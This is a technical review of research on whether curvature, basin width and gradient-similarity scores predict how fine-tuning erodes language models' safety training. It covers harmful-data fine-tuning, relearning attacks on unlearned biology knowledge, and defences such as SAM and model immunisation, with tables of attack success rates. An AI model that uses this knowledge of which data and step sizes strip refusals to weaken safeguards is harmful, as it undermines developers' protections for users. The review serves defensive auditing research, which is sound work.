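Of the three models, Qwen-2 tolerated the longest steps in both directions and gave the most harmful answers. If the tolerated step were a good warning sign, the most tolerant model should have lost the least safety. Three models are too few to dismiss the measure, but this result counts against it.

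The evidence from Yang and colleagues supports the claim that particular steps orthogonal to the alignment direction are dangerous, but not their stronger claim that safety is a narrow corridor along that direction, in which any orthogonal step is dangerous. Harmful directions were almost exactly orthogonal to the alignment direction, at about 89.96°, but so were random directions, at about 89.5°, and Peng and colleagues found random directions safe. These results fit the finding of Ponkshe and colleagues that harmful updates have no special relation to the directions of safety training.

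The paper's defence, after which it is named, adds to the fine-tuning loss a penalty proportional to the squared length of the update's component orthogonal to the alignment direction. It cut harmful answers from 17.6% to 4.0% in Llama-2 on the contaminated news data, with no loss of accuracy, and from 73.6% to 15.2% in Llama-3-8B. Penalising movement along the alignment direction instead had no such benefit.

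This comparison doesn't isolate the role of direction. If the alignment direction is a single vector, almost all of any update is orthogonal to it, so the orthogonal penalty mainly keeps the weights close to where they started, while the alternative penalty restrains almost nothing. A fairer test would be a comparison with a penalty on the length of the whole update. Yang and colleagues also used harmful data to identify the directions to avoid, which reduced harmful answers from 14.8% to 9.0% on average, while the orthogonal penalty reduced them to 3.2%. Keeping the weights close to where they started may therefore account for much of the benefit.

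### Longer pre-training and sensitivity to noise

Noise tests have also linked brittleness to the length of pre-training. *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* tested models of 15 to 90 million weights, trained on 4 to 128 billion tokens, by adding noise of a fixed size to the weights. The longer a model had trained, the more the noise raised its error on ordinary text. Fine-tuning at a fixed learning rate also did more damage to models that had trained longer. Eventually the extra damage outweighed the benefit of the extra training.

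A similar reversal appeared in OLMo-1B. After instruction tuning, the version trained on 3 trillion tokens scored about 2% lower on several standard benchmarks than the version trained on 2.3 trillion. A 7-billion-parameter OLMo showed no such decline up to 3 trillion tokens. All these results concern prediction error and general ability, so they don't show that longer pre-training makes refusals easier to remove.

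Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026), in *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, attribute the sensitivity to the end of pre-training, when developers lower the learning rate and the model's sharpness rises. They also found that four models, each with a billion weights, forgot more when fine-tuned at a high learning rate than at a low one, even when both runs reached the same fine-tuning loss. In one OLMo model, the change in internal representations grew roughly in proportion to the learning rate, while the reduction in loss grew more slowly, so reaching a given loss in large steps changed the representations more. A warning score based on the checkpoint alone can't account for the learning rate a fine-tuner will choose.

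Chen and colleagues report the opposite trend, in which the basin of their small GPT-2 model widened throughout pre-training. The experiments differ in model size, amount of data and learning-rate schedule, any of which might explain the conflict. Until someone varies these separately, an auditor has no good reason to treat the length of pre-training as a warning sign in itself.

### Basin width compared with eigenvalues as an audit signal

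A basin score such as VISAGE has practical advantages over eigenvalues. It requires 4,800 short answers (80 requests at each of 20 steps along three directions) but no gradients or stored vectors. It also counts refusals at a finite distance from the starting weights, which avoids the misleadingly low Hessian reading that a confident model can give when its loss is flat only there.

Peng and colleagues' method also handles some rescaling better. In the earlier model that multiplies two weights, with each weight treated as a layer, noise of 0.1 in each weight changes the product by about 0.14 at (1, 1) and by about 1.0 at the equivalent (10, 0.1). Noise of 10% of each weight, as in their method, changes it by about 0.14 at both. A developer therefore can't improve the score by rescaling whole matrices in pairs, as one could with plain sharpness or with Chen and colleagues' fixed noise. But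 the score also doesn't reflect the real effect of such rescaling on fine-tuning. A developer could also raise the score by training the model to withstand random noise, even if its refusals became no harder to remove.

An audit score most needs to rank models by how much safety they later lose, and the evidence that basin scores can do this is little stronger than the evidence for eigenvalues. Random perturbations can make a model look robust even when fine-tuning on ten harmful examples would break its safety training, and every model fails under worst-case perturbations at the distances tried so far. A useful score would probably need to perturb the weights in directions taken from likely fine-tuning data.

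Chen and colleagues computed two gradient directions for Qwen2.5-7B, one from examples of code with hidden security flaws and the other from safe solutions to the same tasks. In earlier experiments, tuning on the flawed code could make a model give dangerous advice in unrelated conversations, while tuning on the safe code did not. Refusals failed much sooner when the weights were moved along the first direction than along the second, and general knowledge held up equally well along both. The measurement separated a harmful dataset from a harmless one without a full fine-tuning run, though only for one model and one pair of datasets.

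## Tests of whether curvature predicts which fine-tuning runs do damage

To predict damage, a score must be available before fine-tuning starts and must rank runs by how many refusals they later remove. Chen and colleagues' comparison of flawed and safe code met the first condition, but only for one model and one pair of datasets. Springer and colleagues tested a curvature score on seven datasets and two models, but could calculate it only after each run had finished.

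### The Overlap Score

For each weight matrix, their Overlap Score is

(PΔ)ᵀ F (PΔ).

Here Δ is the change fine-tuning made to the matrix, written as a list of numbers, and P is a random projection that compresses it to 4,096 numbers. F is an empirical Fisher matrix built from gradients compressed in the same way. The gradients come from 100 safe answers in BeaverTails, a public collection of questions and answers labelled for safety. Apart from the compression, the score is ΔᵀFΔ from the quadratic formula, so a high score should mean a large loss of safety.

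Springer and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-1.7B and Llama-3.2-3B, two small chat models, on each dataset, once with full fine-tuning and once with LoRA. Gemini 2.5 Flash then rated the models' answers to 520 AdvBench requests on a scale from 1 (harmless) to 5.

The first three datasets in the table are benign: dialogue summaries (SamSum), random Alpaca examples and random maths problems. The fourth also contains benign Alpaca examples, but He and colleagues (2024) chose them because their gradients in Llama-2 resembled those of harmful examples. The next two contain bad financial and medical advice, and the last pairs harmful requests with compliant answers.

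| Fine-tuning data | Qwen, full | Qwen, LoRA | Llama, full | Llama, LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.24 | 1.24 | 1.11 | 1.11 |
| SamSum | 2.15 | 2.07 | 1.77 | 1.10 |
| Alpaca, 100 random | 2.92 | 2.68 | 1.76 | 1.31 |
| GSM8K, 100 random | 3.42 | 3.63 | 1.38 | 1.10 |
| Alpaca, 100 selected | 3.68 | 3.15 | 3.70 | 1.18 |
| Risky financial advice | 3.78 | 3.94 | 3.82 | 4.71 |
| Bad medical advice | 3.86 | 3.92 | 3.65 | 2.46 |
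| Harmful requests and answers | 3.98 | 4.55 | 4.51 | 4.89 |

With full fine-tuning, the bad advice and the harmful answers had much higher Overlap Scores than the three ordinary benign datasets. The selected Alpaca examples raised harmfulness to about 3.7 in both models, but their scores were not clearly different from those of the benign datasets. With LoRA, the score had no clear relation to harmfulness.

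The score therefore worked on the easy cases, since anyone who reads the financial and medical advice can see that it is bad. An auditor needs more help with data that look harmless but still do damage, such as the selected Alpaca examples and the maths problems. The maths problems raised Qwen's harmfulness to 3.42, nearly as high as the bad advice did. Springer and colleagues describe the overlap of the benign datasets as substantially lower, so the score seems to have followed the type of data more closely than the damage.

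The sample is also small. If four of the seven datasets count as dangerous, a random ranking would fill the top three places with dangerous ones about 11% of the time. Testing a second model helps, but the two models' results aren't independent because they use the same datasets.

The score's formula contains Δ, which exists only once the run is over, although Springer and colleagues present the score as a way to assess risk in advance using only the fine-tuning data and a stored Fisher matrix. After the run, an auditor can just send the tuned model harmful requests. A version for use in advance would have to replace Δ with the downstream gradient or the weight change from the first few steps, and it is unclear whether the ranking would still hold.

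### Why the score may fail on the harder cases

Springer and colleagues suggest, plausibly, that noise from the random projection may explain the failure on the selected Alpaca examples. The score averages the squared dot products between the compressed update and the compressed safety gradients. Compression to 4,096 numbers adds, on average, about 1/4,096 to the squared cosine similarity between the update and a gradient. If the true cosine is 0.005, its square is 0.000025 and the noise adds about 0.00024, so about nine tenths of the score is noise. The noise also grows in proportion to the squared length of the update, so a longer update gets a higher score even if it has nothing to do with safety. Comparing the score with the squared length alone would show how much the Fisher matrix adds.

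The score also treats each weight matrix separately, which can hide much of the effect. Each model has 28 layers with seven scored matrices per layer, or 196 in total. If the update to each matrix lowers the log-probability of a safe answer by 0.01, the total change is 1.96, and its square is 3.84. Squaring the contributions before adding them gives only 0.02. If half the matrices instead raise the log-probability by 0.01, the total change is zero, but the sum of squares is still 0.02.

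For LoRA, Springer and colleagues offer two explanations. The first is that LoRA introduces "intruder dimensions", strong new directions in the weight matrices that make the original Fisher matrix less informative. The second is that LoRA strengthens curvature coupling, the part of their Alignment Instability Condition that bends the fine-tuning path into sensitive directions, and that a first-order score can't capture this. The second explanation doesn't fit the formula, because Δ is the total change over the run and already includes any bend in the path. More likely, the Fisher matrix at the starting weights no longer describes the model well by the end of the run.

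Springer and colleagues also plot the eigenvalues of F, which fall steeply, as evidence that safety depends on few directions. The plot is weaker evidence than it looks because F is built from 100 gradients and so has at most 100 nonzero eigenvalues. Nearly all of its 4,096 eigenvalues would be zero for any model and any type of answer.

### How well the quadratic formula predicts the size of the damage

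A ranking can be right even if the predicted amounts are wrong. Watts and colleagues tested the predicted amounts, though for pre-training loss instead of a safety loss. They fine-tuned their models on StarCoder, a dataset of code, and put each run's actual weight change into the quadratic formula. They then compared the predicted pre-training loss with the measured loss for different amounts of pre-training, different learning rates and two optimisers.

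The formula usually predicted more damage than occurred, so Watts and colleagues treat it as a rough upper bound. Its predictions were close at low fine-tuning learning rates but increasingly too high at higher ones. They were also less accurate for models with more pre-training. An audit that compared models using this formula would therefore overstate the fragility of a model with long pre-training relative to one with less.

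Even the direction of the error is uncertain. *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* found the opposite error in an OLMo model, and the safety loss of a model that refuses confidently may behave the same way. An upper bound for the pre-training loss therefore should not reassure anyone about safety.

### Curvature while a model reverts

*A loss curvature account of fine-tuning fragility*, a paper from a workshop at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, follows the damage as it happens. It fine-tunes Pythia-70M, a small language model, on mixtures of narrow data and pre-training text. It calls the share of narrow data the concentration. The model then trains on pre-training text alone, and the fine-tuned skill begins to disappear. If δ is the weight change in one step of this reversion phase, the fine-tuned loss changes by about

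gᵀδ + ½δᵀHδ,

where g and H are the gradient and the Hessian of the fine-tuned loss. The first term measures conflict between the two kinds of training, and the second measures curvature along the step.

As concentration rose, the curvature term became more important, and curvature along the direction of the reversion steps rose steadily. The paper concludes that curvature can erase a fine-tuned behaviour even when the gradients of the two losses don't conflict.

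The first result could arise without any change in curvature. A model that trained on a higher share of narrow data probably fits those data better, so its gradient g is closer to zero at the start of reversion. The curvature term then makes up a larger share of the change because the gradient term is smaller. The second result is harder to explain this way, because it concerns the curvature itself.

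Splitting the change in loss step by step can also understate the role of curvature. Suppose the fine-tuned loss is ½ × 100x², the model starts at the minimum, and each step raises x by 0.01. After ten steps the loss has risen by 0.5. The curvature term contributes 0.005 per step, or 0.05 in total, and the gradient term contributes the other 0.45. But the gradient was zero at the start and became positive only because the loss is curved. The share assigned to curvature here falls with each step away from the minimum.

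The paper gives stronger evidence that directional curvature causes forgetting than it does for the coupling that Springer and colleagues propose. It measures the curvature of the loss that training raises, whereas coupling depends on the curvature of the loss that training reduces. The results also come from a model with 70 million parameters, and the paper measures curvature while the damage is happening. For auditors, the paper usefully suggests that safety training on a narrow dataset may be more brittle than safety training mixed with ordinary text.

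Curvature matters less while a loss still has a clear slope. *First-Order Predictable but Pairwise Fragile* (2026) studied seven trained language models and found that, at the step sizes tested, the slope alone predicted most of the change in a task's loss along its own gradient. Curvature along that gradient was unusually large in magnitude, but it was not always positive. It exceeded the curvature along all 64 random directions in only four of the seven models.

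The two papers are compatible. The loss on a new task has a steep slope, so the gradient term dominates, whereas the loss on a fully learned skill has almost no slope, so curvature determines how quickly the model loses it. Refusals in a well-trained model should behave more like a fully learned skill, but in a model with unfinished safety training they may behave more like a new task.

### Relative critical sharpness with a safety loss

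Relative critical sharpness, from Kalra and colleagues, can be computed before a run. It involves two losses. Loss 2 is the one that training reduces, and it supplies an update direction u. Loss 1 is the one to protect. The relative critical learning rate is the smallest η for which

L₁(θ − ηu) > L₁(θ),

and the relative critical sharpness is 2/η. A high value means that even a short step along u raises loss 1.

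In a test on OLMo-2 7B, the measure predicted that the best mixture of web text and maths would be about 70% web text. The training runs that checked this prediction also varied the learning rate. Maths scores improved most with little web text and a high learning rate, which took the model beyond the critical step. General knowledge held up best when the model stayed within that step. The best compromise was about 60% web text at a learning rate of 0.00003.

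The forecast of 70% pre-training data was close to the best value of 60%, but a simple guess would have done as well. OLMo-2's developers used about 50% at this stage, which is equally close. When Kalra and colleagues applied the measure to the developers' actual mixture, it gave 60%, but they have not yet tested that figure by training.

It is also unclear how much of the forecast came from curvature. If loss 1 is quadratic and has gradient g₁ and Hessian H₁, the relative critical sharpness is

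uᵀH₁u / (g₁ᵀu).

The numerator is curvature, and the denominator measures how closely the two losses align on the direction of the step. If curvature stays at 2 while the alignment falls from 1 to 0.1, the relative sharpness rises from 2 to 20. An update computed mostly on maths probably aligns less with the gradient on web text, which could explain much of the tenfold difference that Kalra and colleagues found at that end of the range. Comparing the forecast with one based on g₁ᵀu alone would show whether it does.

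Kalra and colleagues state the definition for any pair of losses, so loss 1 could be a loss on refusals. But the definition breaks down for a model with thorough safety training, because at a minimum of the safety loss, g₁ is zero and any step in a curved direction raises that loss. The critical learning rate is then zero for nearly every dataset, and the relative sharpness is infinite. For models close to the minimum, small errors in the safety gradient would determine the result.

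One solution is to allow a small increase in the safety loss, τ, and find the step at which the loss exceeds it. At the minimum, that step is about √(2τ/uᵀH₁u). With τ = 0.05, it is 0.32 for a dataset whose update has curvature 1 and 0.032 for one with curvature 100. An auditor could carry out the test as follows:

1. Compute the optimiser's update u on a sample of likely downstream data, without changing the model.
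2. Move the weights a trial distance along u and measure the safety loss on harmful requests.
3. Double or halve the distance until the allowed increase lies between two trials, then narrow the gap.
4. Compare the result with the distance that a typical fine-tuning run covers.

Counting refusals in the second step would take longer than measuring the loss, but it would avoid the problem that the loss can look misleadingly flat when the model is confident. Unlike VISAGE, which averages over random directions, this test would move in a direction set by the downstream data. It would still miss any bend in the fine-tuning path because it moves along a single straight line.

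Nobody appears to have published such a test with a safety loss and then fine-tuned the model on several datasets to check the forecasts.

### Gradient similarity without curvature

The main alternatives to curvature use only gradients. If training on an example pushes the weights in the same direction as training on a harmful answer, the example is probably risky. He et al. used this idea to choose the Alpaca examples in the earlier table. In their test, 100 selected examples raised the attack success rate above 70%, compared with 13% for 100 random ones.

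In *Follow the Gradient*, Reddy, Abbas and colleagues (2026) made the method fast enough for a whole post-training dataset. They computed each example's gradient for only the last four transformer blocks and compressed it. Scoring the 939,343 examples of Tulu 3, a public instruction dataset, took about an hour on eight H100 GPUs. They then removed the 20% of examples whose gradients were most similar to those of unsafe answers.

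Training on the data left after filtering reduced the success rate of GCG, an attack that adds an optimised string of text to a harmful request, by up to 22%. This held for Qwen, Llama and OLMo models, and general ability mostly held steady or improved. The filter worked better than He and colleagues' method and better than a language model that judged the content of the examples. Reddy and colleagues scored the data before training on them, so this was a test of prediction.

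Their other test was retrospective. They collected harmful answers from two models that had become broadly harmful after training on insecure code, then checked whether the gradients of the insecure code resembled those of the harmful answers more than the gradients of similar secure code did. A random insecure example had a higher similarity score than a random secure one 86.5% of the time in a Mistral model but only 60.4% in a Qwen model (chance is 50%). The signal did not always carry over when the harmful answers came from a different model.

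LoRIF, the method that Reddy and colleagues built on, includes a curvature correction. It scores a pair of examples as g₁ᵀH⁻¹g₂, where g₁ and g₂ are their gradients and H is a curvature matrix. Reddy and colleagues dropped the correction because they needed only a ranking, not exact estimates of influence. But the correction can change a ranking. Suppose H has curvature 100 along one weight and 0.01 along another, and the gradient of a harmful answer is (1, 1). Training example A has gradient (1, 0) and example B has gradient (0, 0.5). The correction changes A's score from 1 to 0.01 and B's from 0.5 to 50, so B moves ahead of A.

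| | Plain similarity | With curvature correction |
|---|---|---|
| Example A | 1 | 0.01 |
| Example B | 0.5 | 50 |

Plain similarity ranks A as the greater risk, but the corrected score ranks B far higher. The filter's success shows that a ranking without curvature can be useful. The reported comparisons of design choices did not test whether curvature would add anything, because they varied the compression, the number of blocks, the text length and the model size, but not the correction.

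### Drift along fixed directions

*From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares each example's update with two fixed directions in weight space. The danger direction points from the original model to a copy trained on harmful data, and the safety direction to a copy with more safety training. An example's risk score is the projection of its one-step update onto the danger direction minus the projection onto the safety direction, after scaling the update in each weight matrix to length 1.

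For short distances, the unscaled score treats an example as risky if the harmful copy assigns it a higher probability than the safe copy does. An auditor with both copies could therefore approximate the ranking by running each example through both, without computing gradients. Wang and colleagues report that their score worked on three models and two datasets, and that it transferred between model families and from LoRA to full fine-tuning.

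They also tracked Qwen3-8B as it trained on 5,000 Dolly examples. Early on, the weights moved quickly along the danger direction, to a projection of about 6, while a safety score fell only from 5 to 4. The movement then slowed, but the safety score collapsed below 1. Movement along the safety direction stayed close to zero throughout. The late collapse is consistent with a safety basin.

In *A Gravitational Interpretation of Fine-Tuning Reversion*, Poppi and Lukas (2026) propose that later training pulls a model back towards the state that its long early training created. They define a reversion direction from the model's training history and compare it with the change in internal representations during benign tuning. The cosine similarity between the two was 0.43 after the first update and 0.65 by step 20. Blocking movement along this direction lowered the similarity after 100 steps from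 0.65 to −0.21, and harmfulness fell from 19.0% to 8.5%, with little loss in task performance.

The intervention is good evidence that the direction is related to the damage, but weaker evidence that it would work as a warning score. All 24 measurements exceeded the 99th percentile for random directions, but this is an easy standard to meet. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, for example, that percentile is a cosine of only about 0.04, and changes due to training are rarely random. A warning score has to separate harmful runs from harmless ones, and a similarity that is high in every run may not do so. Computing the direction also requires an earlier checkpoint, which developers have but don't always release.

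Springer and colleagues theorise that fine-tuning starts out orthogonal to the sensitive directions and then curves towards them, so movement in a harmful direction should begin slowly and accelerate. But Wang and colleagues found the fastest movement at the start, and Poppi and Lukas found substantial similarity after one update. These results suggest that early updates in these runs overlapped directly with the harmful direction, which a first-order test could detect.

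The evidence is indirect, because neither direction is defined by the steepest eigenvectors of a safety Fisher matrix, and Poppi and Lukas measured representations rather than weights. Some of the movement may also occur in all fine-tuning. Ponkshe and colleagues found that a harmful update overlapped more with an update from maths training than with the update from the safety training it undid, so a projection on the danger direction could partly measure how much a model has learned from any kind of training.

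### Similarity between safety data and downstream data

Hidden states can also be used to compare whole datasets, without gradients. Hsiung, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning*, propose that refusals are more brittle when the safety data resemble the later fine-tuning data. To control the safety data, they built their own chat models from a version of Llama-2-7B that had no safety training. They trained it on 52,000 instruction-following examples mixed with 1,000 or 5,000 safety examples, which they chose for high similarity to a downstream task, for low similarity, or at random. They measured similarity as the cosine between the hidden states that a model without safety training produced for the last token of each example.

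Hsiung and colleagues found that models whose safety data closely resembled the downstream data had attack success rates up to 10.33 percentage points higher after downstream tuning than models whose safety data resembled it less. They tested harmful and benign tasks, and repeated the experiment with four other base models of 0.6 to 13 billion parameters. They suggest that a model trained for safety on a narrow set of examples overfits to them, so similar downstream data can easily overwrite what it learned.

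The experiment changes the proposed cause and measures the result, which is a strength. But the 10.33-point difference is the largest of many, and Cao and colleagues found a median gap of 5 points between runs that differed only in their random seed. Choosing safety examples by similarity also changes their topics and wording, which might affect brittleness in other ways.

A preliminary test found that similarity within the fine-tuning data also affects harmfulness, and that near-identical harmless requests can do more damage than examples chosen for their similarity to harmful data. Hsiung and colleagues grouped Alpaca examples by hidden state and tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 examples from one group of requests for lists. Harmfulness rose from 0% to 56.3%, compared with 40.7% for the 100 examples most similar to harmful data. On Dolly, the figures were 68.7% and 52.3%.

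Both kinds of similarity can be measured before fine-tuning and take little computation. Most developers keep their safety data private, so an outside auditor usually can't compare it with the downstream data and can measure only the similarity within the downstream data. No published test seems to have compared either measure with a curvature score on the same runs.

### A small test with the alarm rule fixed in advance

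Most of these studies chose and judged their measures on the same experiments. A LessWrong post about catastrophic forgetting and safety erosion, by a self-described outsider to the field, fixed its rules before the final runs. The author trained a small transformer on an ordinary task and a refusal behaviour, then on an unrelated task. An alarm tracked several internal signals, including a Fisher-based measure of how much the new task's gradient pointed in directions on which protected behaviour depends.

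In all three runs, the alarm went off at step 60, before refusals collapsed at steps 210, 300 and 2,000. It came too late for the ordinary task, where accuracy had already fallen below 90% between steps 10 and 20. The alarm also did not indicate when refusals would fail, since it came at the same step each time while the step of collapse varied almost tenfold. A simpler signal, the gap between the model's scores for refusing and complying, shrank steadily in all three runs, with a half-life of about 40 to 150 steps. The model is far too small to support conclusions about chat models, but the design is worth copying, adding runs that leave refusals intact to measure false alarms.

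The table compares the tests by what they predicted and when an auditor could have had the result.

| Test | What it predicted or explained | When it can be computed | Models | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overlap Score (Springer and colleagues) | Harmfulness after tuning on seven datasets | After tuning | 2 | Type of data and harmfulness score |
| Quadratic formula (Watts and colleagues) | Rise in pre-training loss | After tuning | Models from several pre-training runs | Measured loss |
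| Curvature during reversion (*A loss curvature account of fine-tuning fragility*) | Loss of a fine-tuned skill | During later training | 1 | Gradient term |
| Relative critical sharpness (Kalra and colleagues) | Best share of web text | Before tuning, with downstream data | 1 | Results of training on a range of mixtures |
| Gradient similarity (Reddy and colleagues) | Which examples make a model easier to attack | Before tuning, with downstream data | 3 families | Unfiltered data, a language-model judge and an earlier gradient method |
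| Danger and safety directions (Wang and colleagues) | Risk of each example | Before tuning, with downstream data and two further trained copies | 3 | Measured safety after tuning |
| Reversion direction (Poppi and Lukas) | Drift in representations and harmfulness | Direction before tuning, drift during it | 24 measurements across runs | Random directions, and runs with the direction blocked |
| Data similarity (Hsiung and colleagues) | Attack success rate after tuning | Before tuning, with safety and downstream data | 5 | Low-similarity and random safety data |
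| Alarm with fixed rules (LessWrong post) | Collapse of refusals | During tuning | 1 toy model, 3 runs | Time of the measured collapse |

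## Experiments that change curvature during training

If high curvature makes safety training brittle, lowering the curvature and changing nothing else should make refusals last longer. This is a stronger test than ranking runs by a curvature score, because the score can track another cause, such as how far the weights moved. A convincing experiment would measure the change in curvature, give every model the same later fine-tuning, and count the refusals afterwards. No experiment so far does all of this for a chat model.

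### Sharpness-aware minimisation

Ordinary training lowers the loss at the current weights. Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) instead lowers the highest loss within a short distance ρ of them. Each training step goes as follows:

1. Compute the gradient g at the current weights θ.
2. Move uphill to θ + ρg/‖g‖, which is roughly the worst point within distance ρ.
3. Compute the gradient at that point.
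4. Return to θ and take a step down along the new gradient.

For the safety loss ½(100x² + 0.01y²), the gradient at x = 0.01 and y = 1 is (1, 0.01). With ρ = 0.05, the uphill point is about (0.06, 1.0005), where the gradient is (6, 0.01). SAM therefore moves the weights six times as far as ordinary training does along the steep direction, and equally far along the flat one.

Curvature is constant in this example but varies in a network, where SAM favours flatter regions. If two minima have equal loss but sharpness 100 and 1, the loss within a distance of 0.05 rises by at most 0.125 at the first and 0.00125 at the second. *Towards LLM Unlearning Resilient to Relearning Attacks* (Fan, Jia and colleagues, 2025) shows that for small ρ, SAM approximately minimises L(θ) + ρ‖g‖. The second term penalises the slope, and curvature affects training because the gradient of ‖g‖ is Hg/‖g‖.

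### One checkpoint, three ways of tuning it

Guo and colleagues tuned each of their six models on Alpaca in three ways: ordinary full fine-tuning, an adaptive version of SAM that scales each weight's perturbation by the weight's size, and LoRA. The table gives attack success rates, averaged over two random seeds.

| Model | 100 examples: ordinary | Adaptive SAM | LoRA | 5,000 examples: ordinary | Adaptive SAM | LoRA |
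|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, as released | 75.4% | 63.3% | 2.4% | 71.2% | 68.5% | 44.8% |
| Llama, 256 safety examples | 85.7% | 77.6% | 24.5% | 74.8% | 67.3% | 58.8% |
| Llama, 10,000 safety examples | 59.6% | 42.1% | 11.0% | 67.6% | 49.4% | 31.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, as released | 63.6% | 32.7% | 4.5% | 57.9% | 60.3% | 9.1% |
| Qwen, 256 safety examples | 72.4% | 18.7% | 0.1% | 69.4% | 52.1% | 21.2% |
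| Qwen, 10,000 safety examples | 67.5% | 24.5% | 2.5% | 57.6% | 34.2% | 16.7% |

After 100 examples, adaptive SAM lowered the rate by 8 to 18 percentage points in the Llama models and by 31 to 54 points in the Qwen models. Guo and colleagues conclude that this protection weakens with more data. It weakened in five of the six models, but in the Llama model with 10,000 safety examples the reduction was 17.5 points after 100 examples and 18.2 after 5,000.

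They attribute the protection to lower sharpness in the last layers, but report no Fisher measurements for the adaptive SAM or LoRA runs. Adaptive SAM flattens the loss it trains on, here the Alpaca loss, so the safety loss may not have become flatter. If curvature coupling is real, a flatter Alpaca loss could still help preserve refusals, because the fine-tuning path would bend less.

A simpler explanation is that these runs changed the model less. In the Llama model with 10,000 safety examples, training on 100 Alpaca examples lowered the MMLU score by about 16 points with ordinary tuning and 10 with adaptive SAM, but raised it by 2 points with LoRA. The published comparison doesn't match the runs by how well they learned Alpaca. The runs also used different batch sizes (20 for ordinary tuning, 10 for adaptive SAM and 32 for LoRA), and LoRA's learning rate was four times as high. The smaller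 batches don't obviously favor adaptive SAM, because they gave it twice as many steps as ordinary tuning in which to degrade the model.

Who chose the training method matters more to an auditor. A company that runs a fine-tuning service can require its customers to use LoRA or SAM, but the developer of an open model can't impose either on its users. The three runs in each row of the table began from the same checkpoint, so an auditor could not have distinguished their outcomes from measurements of that checkpoint alone.

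### Flattening the loss before release

Fan and colleagues applied SAM before release, but to unlearning rather than refusals. Unlearning trains a model to lose particular knowledge, and a relearning attack fine-tunes it on a few examples to restore that knowledge. They trained Zephyr-7B-beta, an open chat model, to lose knowledge of hazardous biology using negative preference optimisation, which treats the unwanted answers as examples to avoid. The table gives accuracy on a multiple-choice test of that knowledge, where guessing scores about 25%.

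| Relearning data | No flattening | SAM | Random weight noise | Direct curvature penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26% | 26% | 26% | 25% |
| 20 examples, one pass | 43% | 30% | 35% | 38% |
| 60 examples, one pass | 63% | 55% | 59% | 57% |
| 20 examples, three passes | 63% | 41% | 58% | 48% |

SAM gave the best protection in each case and lowered MMLU scores by about two points. Later data unrelated to biology (60 examples of news classification, school maths or film reviews) also brought back less knowledge with SAM than without it. This is the closest any of these experiments comes to flattening a model before benign tuning. SAM did little at ρ = 0.001 and interfered with the unlearning at ρ = 0.1.

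The evidence that the loss became flatter consists of plots along two random directions in weight space. The plots look smoother, but if only a few directions are steep, random ones miss them almost completely, and Fan and colleagues report no eigenvalues. The penalty aimed most directly at curvature protected less well than SAM, but this comparison is hard to interpret because nobody checked that the two methods lowered curvature by the same amount.

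Rosati and colleagues found much less benefit when they repeated the comparison on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with a longer attack. At a learning rate of 0.000005, relearning took 73 steps with SAM and 66 without. At 0.00001, it took 43 steps with SAM and 40 without. Neither difference exceeded the spread between runs. SAM may delay only the first few steps, which would matter against an attack with 20 examples but hardly at all against an attacker who keeps training.

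In theory, plain flattening should offer little protection, because a flatter loss tolerates a larger learning rate and an attacker can compensate by taking bigger steps.

### Making harmful training slow

Other researchers therefore want the curvature of the loss on harmful data to vary more across directions. The condition number κ is the largest singular value of the Hessian divided by the smallest, and a loss with a large κ is ill-conditioned. The most sharply curved direction limits the learning rate, which makes progress along the flattest direction very slow. For the loss ½(100x² + 0.01y²), κ is 10,000. At a learning rate of 0.01, gradient descent removes the error in x in one step but needs about 6,900 steps to halve the error in y.

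Zheng, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Model Immunization from a Condition Number Perspective*, used this to "immunise" models against a harmful task. In their setting, the attacker trains only a final linear layer on top of fixed features. With squared error, the Hessian of that layer depends only on the features, so a developer can change the features to raise κ for the harmful task without raising it for other tasks. This is possible only if the main directions of variation in the harmful task's data differ from those in the other tasks' data.

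These experiments are the clearest demonstration that a developer can change curvature on purpose, because κ was measured before and after. In a linear model of house prices, κ rose 19-fold for the task standing in for a harmful one and fell to a nineteenth for the other. In a vision transformer, with recognising car models as the "harmful" task, κ rose 7.9-fold for cars and fell to a third for ImageNet, a general image collection. Training the last layer on cars became slower, while ImageNet accuracy rose from 81.8% to 82.8%. In a smaller network, ResNet18, κ rose only 2.4-fold for cars and ImageNet accuracy fell from 68.2% to 62.4%. None of the experiments involved a language model or an attacker who trains all the weights.

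The method did not carry over to Llama-2-7B. In *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers*, Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2026) adapted it to that model, which they then fine-tuned on film reviews with a fifth of them replaced by harmful examples. A moderation model flagged 38.6% of its answers to malicious prompts as harmful, compared with 36.3% after ordinary safety training.

One reason is that a large κ slows the approach to the minimum, but not necessarily the fall in the loss. In the example above, a single step from (1, 1) lowers the loss from 50.005 to 0.005, because almost all of the loss came from the steep direction. Language models are also already very ill-conditioned. Meterez and colleagues resolved eigenvalues about 1.5 million times smaller than the largest in a model that trained normally. Halving the error along such a direction would take about a million steps at a learning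 rate of one over the sharpness. Harmful fine-tuning works in dozens of steps, so it evidently doesn't need the flattest directions.

Nguyen and colleagues therefore also aim for a plateau, a region where the harmful loss has little slope. Their method, BECON, penalises any drop in the harmful loss after one small step of harmful training, and is also designed to raise κ. The results below are for Llama-2-7B, tuned on school maths with a fifth of the data harmful.

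| Safety training | Harmful answers after tuning |
|---|---|
| Ordinary | 23.9% |
| With the condition-number term | 20.1% |
| With the plateau term | 10.4% |
| With both (BECON) | 3.7% |

Most of the effect here came from the plateau, the condition-number term. On film reviews, that term alone lowered harmful answers from 36.3% to 12.5%, and it also did well in the Gemma and Qwen models. But it is unclear whether it works through curvature. The program can't compute the condition number κ for a large model, so it splits each batch of harmful examples into parts, then lowers the smallest squared gradient and raises the largest. Those gradients are also the slopes that harmful training would follow, so a run with only this term changes both slope and estimated curvature.

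Nguyen and colleagues directly measured the spectrum of only one LoRA module, in a 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen model. Its largest singular value rose and its smallest fell, as intended. They did not measure the spectra of the models with 7 to 9 billion parameters used for the results above.

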